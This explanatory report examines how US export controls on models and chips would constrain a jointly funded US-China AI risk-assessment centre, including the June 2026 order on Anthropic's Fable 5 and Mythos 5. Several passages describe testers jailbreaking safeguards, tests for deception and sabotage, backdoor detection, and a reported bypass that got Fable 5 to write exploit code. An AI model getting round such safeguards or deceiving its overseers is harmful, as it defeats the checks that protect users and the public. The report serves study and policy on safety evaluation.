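# Joint government centres for AI risk assessment under export controls

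## What a joint AI risk-assessment centre would do, and what counts as an export

A joint AI risk-assessment centre would be a body that two or more governments fund and run together to find out what harm an advanced AI model could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards against it work. It would mainly study frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some governments already have national institutes for this work, and some of those institutes have tested models together. Washington has also shared centres with Beijing and Moscow in other fields, such as clean energy and nuclear risk. As of early December 2026, the United States and China had no publicly known, jointly funded centre for assessing AI risk.

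Export controls are one obstacle to such a centre. They require government permission before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign persons. An assessor needs close access to a model to judge it, and American law treats giving a foreigner close enough access to controlled technology as an export, even if she never leaves the building.

### From access to report

The centre's work has four steps. It first obtains access to a model, preferably before public release, while the developer can still delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. Access depends largely on the developer's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) notes that developers mostly decide what outsiders may see.

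The centre then tests for dangerous capabilities, such as developing chemical or biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute that Google supported, distinguish these tests from propensity tests, which look for behaviour such as deception or sabotage, and "human uplift" tests, which measure how much a model helps a malicious person carry out a harmful task in practice. All of these tests can miss a real danger or report one that does not exist, and haste makes both errors more likely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's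 Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

In the third step, testers attack the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Testers try to get past both, for instance with "jailbreaks", prompts written to make the model ignore its training. They do this better if they know how the filters work and where the thresholds are set, but the same information would help a real attacker.

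The centre's last step would be to report its findings. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is a public example. It draws on two years of government-led testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, according to the AI Security Institute's factsheet (2025). Much of what testers find cannot go into a public report. Charnock and colleagues warn that full transcripts may contain details about particular pathogens or weak points in the safeguards. A joint centre would therefore probably write a fuller report for a few readers and a less detailed one for the public, and having two versions has legal consequences of its own.

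### How close an assessor can get

The shallowest form of access is the public API, the interface through which any customer sends prompts to a model over the internet and receives answers. An assessor with only this access tests the product as sold, when the model is already on the market. Safeguards may hide what the model could do without them, and request limits may keep the sample too small for firm statistics.

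An assessor can learn much more through an API with the safeguards off. The developer can disable the filters and supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse. The assessor can then estimate the worst the model could do for someone who had defeated its protections. If the developer also shows the model's written chain of reasoning, the assessor can better tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Charnock and colleagues still class this as "black-box" access, because the assessor sees only inputs and outputs. No set of prompts covers everything that users might type, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

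"Grey-box" access is an intermediate level, in which the developer may reveal the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or let the assessor train the model further on chosen data. The assessor can use the probabilities to estimate directly how often a rare answer would appear, whereas sampling might take thousands of attempts. An outsider may also be able to use them to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, which companies guard as trade secrets.

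An assessor with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can observe and alter the model's internal states. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such "white-box" methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. But anyone with a copy of the weights can also run and modify the model without the developer's involvement. The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and granting white-box access through a special interface or on its premises.

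Training records provide another kind of evidence. An assessor can use the make-up of the training data to infer which dangerous subjects the model has learned about, and to check a company's claim to have removed them. Brundage and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access and include source code, logs and internal documents in it. They also include helpful-only models, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access, so two governments drafting an agreement would have to define these terms themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe access at the deeper levels as highly limited at present, even for assessors from friendly countries.

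Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk from outside access, starting with theft of the model, and they include state-sponsored actors among those who might exploit that access. Their framework covers private evaluators but not government regulators. A centre shared by rival states would make a foreign state a partner, and the usual contracts and confidentiality agreements look weaker there because a developer can't easily sue a foreign government for a leak.

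### The institutes that exist and the bodies that might

National institutes do most government assessment of AI risk today. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The two work together, and the AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In 2025 the US government shifted CAISI's focus towards national security, and its tasks now include searching for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. That would be an odd starting point for a joint centre in which an adversary held half the seats, though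 both sides could conceivably share an interest in detecting hidden behaviour.

A joint body could take three forms. In a bilateral centre, two governments set up one institution, or twinned offices, under a single agreement. In a network, each country keeps its own institute, and the institutes agree on common methods and compare results. The AI Security Institute belongs to one such network, now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The third form is a treaty organisation with its own staff, budget and legal personality, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

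Export law affects each arrangement differently. Members of a network can keep every model in its home country and exchange only findings. A bilateral centre gains most from having both countries' testers work in the same room, but that creates problems when they share controlled technology. A treaty organisation would not avoid these problems just by being international, because its testers keep their citizenship, and citizenship matters under American law.

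Governments can fund any of these bodies in two ways. Under parallel funding, each government pays its own researchers within a common programme, so salaries, equipment and usually custody of the data stay national. Under pooled funding, the governments pay into one budget, which the joint body spends. Pooling lets a director hire the best people and buy computers in the centre's own name. It also means that each government pays for work by the other's nationals, and the two must agree in advance who owns the results. The choice matters less for export control, where the basic test is what technology reaches whom, regardless of who pays the salary. UK AISI's Alignment Project shows that funders in this field can combine, since a coalition of partners had brought its total to £27 million by February 2026. It pays for research projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what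 people intend, not for a shared testing centre.

The United States and China have held talks on AI but have not set up a joint risk-assessment centre. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) trace the official talks to a first meeting in Geneva in 2024 and call their outcomes modest. They propose a dialogue on military AI, a leaders' summit and meetings of technical experts, but not a jointly funded centre.

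### What American law counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (August 2026 version), BIS has jurisdiction over nearly everything located in the United States, American items wherever they are, and some foreign products that contain American parts or derive from American technology. Whether a transaction subject to the EAR needs a licence, which is BIS's permission to proceed, depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

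| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Example in a joint centre |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner | A developer in California sends model weights to a laboratory in Geneva |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A British tester reads training code in California |
| Re-export | Sending an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Geneva laboratory forwards the weights to Singapore |
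| Deemed re-export | Releasing such technology abroad to a national of a third country | A Chinese employee in Geneva reads the training code |
| In-country transfer | A change of end use or end user within one foreign country | The Geneva laboratory hands the weights to a Swiss university |

BIS can also target licence requirements at particular parties. Exports under the EAR to foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence, which BIS usually refuses, so a single listed partner could stop an exchange that the general rules would allow. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for named exports, without first making a rule for everyone.

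Suppose a Chinese tester works in a laboratory in California, typing prompts into a model and reading its answers. For years, most lawyers would have seen no export in this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code changes hands. (The Commerce Department departed from this view in its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models.) Now suppose a colleague opens a document on the design of the model's filters, which we may assume is controlled technology, and the tester reads it over his shoulder. Visual inspection that reveals technology is a "release", and so is his spoken explanation of how the filters work. Giving her a password that opens the document requires the same authorisation as giving her the document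 itself. BIS treats the release as an export to China even though no object has crossed a border.

If the tester were British, the same release would be an export to the United Kingdom, and the answer on the licence might well differ. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone born in Shanghai who later became British counts as British. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to holders of an American green card, and that it exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. To hire someone on certain work visas, an American employer must certify in the petition whether the job will involve a release that needs a licence, as the New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* describes.

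It is less certain which parts of a model the deemed-export rule covers. The rule applies to technology and source code but not to object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Weights don't closely resemble either kind of code. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to its control list, classing them as technology. The second Trump administration did not enforce this measure, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) BIS formally rescinded it that November, in a measure mainly about chips. Mayer Brown regards the June order as the first time that Commerce treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. A lawyer advising a joint centre in late 2026 could therefore be fairly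 confident about what counts as a release, but much less sure which parts of a model the deemed-export rule covers.

Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and the owner does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country such as China. But testers have to decrypt the material to assess it, and the exemption no longer applies once they do.

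### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions leave a good deal of AI research outside the EAR. Unclassified technology and software count as "published", and so are free of these controls, once the public can obtain them without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on an open website is enough, as is presenting them at a conference open to the interested public, though encryption software and some firearms files have stricter rules. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that the 2025 control on weights likewise left out published weights. Depending on licence terms, that would cover many open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A centre that tested only such models, which can no longer be recalled, could have Chinese and American staff work together with little risk of breaking the deemed-export rule, provided that its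 testing tools and know-how were equally open.

Fundamental research is the other exclusion. It means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology that arises from such research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion covers only what comes out of the research, so controlled technology that a company releases to researchers for their work stays controlled. The centre's confidential reports are also a problem. A sponsor may check a manuscript for its own proprietary information without ending the exclusion, but if the centre withholds a result because it describes a working jailbreak, any technology in that result comes under the EAR. Handling a dangerous finding responsibly can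 therefore mean that one half of the staff needs a licence to show it to the other half.

A narrower exclusion may be more useful in practice. Technology that a participant releases while developing a standard for publication is not subject to the EAR if it belongs to the least controlled categories. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts procedures for checking conformity to a standard as part of this work. Under this exclusion, two rival governments could write common test methods without showing each other any closed models.

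Europe's equivalent of the EAR is the EU dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821. It also treats electronic transmission out of the Union as an export, and its control lists exclude information in the public domain and basic scientific research. It has no general deemed-export rule like the American one, though help given to a visitor from outside the Union can need authorisation where the authorities have warned of a weapons-related or military use. The same Chinese tester might therefore face fewer restrictions in Paris than in California, unless she was testing an American model, to which US re-export rules would still apply. China has its own export and data laws, which would apply to whatever the Chinese side contributed.

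## Chip controls and the computing power a joint centre needs

A centre that tested models only through their developers' APIs would need few chips of its own, because the models would run on the developers' machines. But American and Chinese staff could most easily test open-weight models together, and the centre would have to run those itself. It would also need chips to train a model further, for instance to learn how cheaply someone could remove its safeguards. The most capable chips for this work are American designs, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022.

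### How many chips testing takes

The minimum number of chips a joint centre needs depends on how much memory each chip has. A model with one trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, needs about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though no longer the company's best, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them, the usual number in one server, can just hold the model, and sixteen leave comfortable room for long tasks. Testers often repeat a task thousands of times, so they might want to run ten copies at once, which would take 160 chips. Retraining all of the weights with common methods takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or at least 114 H200s, but methods that adjust only a small part of a model need far fewer.

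By this rough estimate, 16 to 200 chips would be enough for a centre to do serious work on a large open-weight model. BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), and its newest rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Sixteen of these chips would be about 2 per cent of the threshold, and 200 would be just over a quarter.

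### From the first controls to licensed H200s

BIS announced its first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022. It said they would limit China's ability to build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). A year later it tightened the technical limits and extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers routing chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any organisation headquartered in China, even at a site in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued at the end of May,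 confirmed that this was still the law.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further by requiring licences worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. A group of close partners had almost free access, arms-embargoed countries such as China had none, and dozens of others, including India, Israel and Poland, received national quotas. A centre in one of the countries with quotas might have had to compete with local companies for chips. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

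The Trump administration then reopened limited chip sales to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 falls within both. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory must also check the chips in the United States before they are exported, although Pillsbury notes that it may test a sample from each batch.

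In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If a joint centre had twin offices, the Chinese one could apply for sixteen H200s, a very small order. It would then have to control who logged in to them.

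### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China. BIS had earlier advised that such rentals, like remote use of software, were not exports, but its rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" departs from that advice.

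Accounts of the rule give conflicting dates. BIS dated its press release 15 November 2026. It filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, the date most news reports use, and the rule was published and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days after publication, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* wrongly gives the end of that period as the date the rule takes effect.

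Under one part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips, and servers that contain them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties, though most other summaries list only the five. The requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports its shipments every month. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting other senior officials, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

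The other part concerns who uses the chips, and it applies to data centres anywhere abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power "to or for" companies that have their headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. According to WilmerHale, American-run data centres are not exempt, and the threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence as a small order. An operator cannot avoid the licence requirement by splitting the work among linked sites. If the operator won't say who owns its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs permission at that point, even if its chips arrived years before, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*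 (2026) explains.

BIS also says that part of this was never allowed, because the 2023 requirement already covered chips abroad when a Chinese organisation bought them or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that interpreted the old rule more narrowly to disclose their violations.

Beijing objected to the rule on 17 November. The commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if it persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning American law applied to other countries' business. China had announced no specific retaliation when the two presidents met in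 Shenzhen two days later, but it has retaliated before. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, when Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded within weeks with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides then shelved their measures.

### Buying or renting chips in a third country

A centre in Singapore would now need an American licence to buy its own chips. A body run by two governments would have no American parent, so the exemption for US-headquartered recipients would not cover it. BIS says it will decide on licences case by case, considering American security interests and the host country's own export controls. Singapore's ministers are asking Washington for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*,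 and a testing centre might benefit from such an arrangement.

Renting chips is easier because an American cloud company can bring them into Singapore without a licence if it files the monthly reports, and the centre would import nothing. The centre would still have to consider the data-centre requirement, but even 200 chips are well below the threshold of about 750. So for most testing of open-weight models, renting from an American company probably avoids the need for a chip licence.

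The 12-million threshold appears to count all the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies, so if a joint centre rented sixteen chips from an operator with large Chinese customers, the operator could still need a licence. A centre in its own small building might face a worse problem. If a Chinese institute were the main remote user there, BIS could apply its reading of the 2023 requirement, which has no such threshold and covers an "entity" of any kind.

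The new data-centre requirement, by contrast, refers to "companies", and law firms' accounts do not explain how BIS would treat a centre run by governments. A Chinese developer that submitted a model for testing would be a company, and the centre would arguably be using computing power "for" it. Holland & Knight also quote BIS as saying that the requirement applies to non-Chinese customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies. A centre planning anything near the threshold would want a written answer from BIS before signing a contract.

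Whether a centre needs a licence for chips depends heavily on the host country. Switzerland, for example, is not on the new list, so a centre in Geneva could probably buy chips without a licence as long as it did not count as a Chinese organisation. If the chips stayed in the United States, no hardware would be exported, and Chinese testers could in principle use them remotely. The deemed-export problem would remain wherever testers saw controlled technology.

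Chinese-made chips also carry legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, and told users to check first that the supplier had every authorisation it needed, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). American staff would therefore need legal clearance before running tests on these chips, even in Beijing.

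### Chinese partners on the Entity List

Even with suitable hardware, the centre would need Chinese partners who could lawfully use it. The Entity List rules out some obvious candidates. BIS added 13 organisations in October 2023 for their work on AI and advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* (2024), BIS added 140 more in December 2024, most of them Chinese, for involvement in making advanced chips or chipmaking equipment or for supporting China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users.

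AI laboratories, unlike chipmakers, would be natural partners for a testing centre. According to 2025 reports, BIS added two to its Entity List that year: Zhipu, which develops open-weight models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. BIS revises the list often, so planners would have to check the current entries before approaching either one.

A listed laboratory can still download open weights, and it could comment on test methods if nobody gave it controlled technology in the process. It would be very unlikely to receive chips. The conditions on H200 sales could also prevent it from using a buyer's chips remotely, because the buyer must keep prohibited parties from logging in, and a listed partner could be one of them.

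The centre would do better to choose a Chinese university or government institute that is not on the list, though this might exclude some of the people who know the leading Chinese models best. If the truce over subsidiaries collapsed, some unlisted organisations could also become unavailable as partners because of who owns them.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Washington was organising its partners while it restricted China's access to chips. On 15 November 2026, the same date as BIS's press release, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The United States signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to the American broadcaster VOA (2026). All ten belong to Pax Silica, an initiative Washington launched in December 2025 to make technology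 supply chains less dependent on suppliers that could use their position as leverage. Singapore therefore joined an American security framework for AI at almost the same time as it appeared on a list of diversion risks.

The declaration covers critical infrastructure, such as ports and power, and "sensitive technology", which includes goods, software and the knowledge used to make them. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that they also plan working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security, and that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later.

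Allies could use the security group to discuss how to test models, and several signatories already have institutes that do such work. As reported, though, the group focuses on securing supply chains and technology, and the declaration does not set up or fund a centre for assessing AI risk. The group could also complicate plans for a centre with Chinese members. A host such as Singapore, which has promised to help protect sensitive knowledge, would have to satisfy Washington that the centre's Chinese staff were not taking any of it back to China. VOA paraphrased China's foreign ministry as responding to the declaration by criticising "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

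### Whether the controls help or hinder cooperation on safety

The case for the controls is that if China cannot easily get enough chips to overtake American developers, American officials can share safety test methods with less fear of losing their country's lead. Bessent has argued that this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that competition would not affect the two presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They reached that agreement in the same week that the November rule took effect, so the controls evidently do not prevent every agreement on AI, though this one did not require either side to buy equipment or share a laboratory.

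Critics say the controls cover far too much. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the AI Diffusion Rule would restrict mainstream computing products around the world "regardless of use case". The association represents companies that want to sell more chips, and its complaint was not about safety research, but the same problem affects a testing centre. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, but has no similar exemption for safety testing. BIS could write one with a low limit on chips and a duty to report who used them, and it would give up very little at the quantities estimated above.

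The controls may also damage the trust that a centre depends on. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely. She blamed the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and the infighting in Washington that left Beijing unsure whom to talk to, more than the rule itself. The rule's origins reflect that infighting, since BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because Congress has not passed a bill that would expressly let the agency control remote access.

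For a centre that needs perhaps 200 chips, frequent changes to the export rules may be a bigger problem than the limits themselves. In under two years BIS introduced a worldwide licensing system, declined to enforce it, allowed H200 sales to China and then restricted rentals elsewhere. Two governments that budgeted for five years of testing could not be sure that their arrangement would remain lawful throughout.

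## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. For years most lawyers had thought that the deemed-export rule did not affect people who only used a model over the internet, but Commerce took a different view. It withdrew the order 18 days later. If its view of the law is right, though, a joint centre's foreign testers may need a licence just to send a prompt to an American model.

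### From a voluntary framework to an order

Ten days earlier, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework for developers to show the government their most capable models. The government could have access for up to 30 days before a developer released a model to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. One clause says that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but the clause does not limit the government's licensing powers under other laws.

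Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers that block potentially harmful requests about cyber security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cyber security programme. The US government and UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

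Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Officials first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

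The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June as an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg saw. The licence requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

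### Reasons and objections

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly explained the government's reasons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

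Anthropic objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, one that unlocks a specific behaviour rather than a whole class of dangerous ones. It later reported that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified recalling a product, developers could release almost nothing new. More than 80 cyber security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

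Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in this result. But Commerce published no evidence, and if a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners offered little protection against this technique. The government had a better argument about future bypasses. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. A model as strong as Mythos 5 would then be much more dangerous than Haiku.

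The order may also have been partly political. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. A joint centre that depended on one developer's models could lose them because of a dispute between that developer and the US government.

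William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, sees no good answer to the underlying problem. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, he argues that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, while loose controls let the technology reach China and Russia. He also doubts that any technical fix can be permanent.

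### The exemptions and the withdrawal

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

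The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. For four days, a foreign engineer at an approved organisation could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, without a licence, but could not use the better protected Fable 5 without one. Commerce had assessed the risk of diversion, meaning that the technology would reach the wrong people. That may explain this seemingly backwards result, because Commerce could check a short list of organisations far more easily than Fable 5's worldwide customers. A joint centre with known staff might benefit from the same reasoning.

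On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter records three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

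Accounts conflict on whether the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5. In a Brookings Institution commentary of 14 July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic had said on 30 June that the controls on both models were over, and Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) also records the directive as revoked that day.

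Both accounts can be right if the Brookings commentary describes who could use Mythos 5 in practice. Anthropic had never offered the model to the public, and the approval of 26 June covered a set of American organisations. When the order ended, the company was still working with the government on extending access to its other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign. On 1 July it announced that it had restored access to both models, but did not specify which partners had regained access to Mythos 5. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic no longer needed a licence but still consulted the government about who could have the model.

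OpenAI accepted similar limits without an export order. In late June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A joint centre could therefore lose access to a model, or never get it, without anyone invoking export law.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports that pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

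Neither provision fits the order well. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. The military-intelligence provision applies to a limited set of countries, yet the order covered Canadians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its fears about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

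The order took a more familiar form, an is-informed letter. Just Security explains that Commerce has regularly sent these letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before broader public rules.

Treating a whole AI model as a controlled item was new, however. Under the EAR, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a design drawing for a machine part. Lutnick did not say which items people would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use. The definition includes the word "models", but according to Mayer Brown that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before models of this kind existed.

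The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a precedent, but its control on weights did not cover access to the models, and Lutnick did not rely on it. A joint centre could have worked much more easily under a control on weights. The weights of a model offered through an API never leave the developer's servers, so the control would not affect ordinary users or testers who only send prompts. It would affect foreign employees and white-box testers who handled the weights directly. Rozenshtein points out that even a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers a developer needs to repair its safeguards.

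### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter, and companies had widely relied on them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against the order in more detail. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights, architecture or source code. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release.

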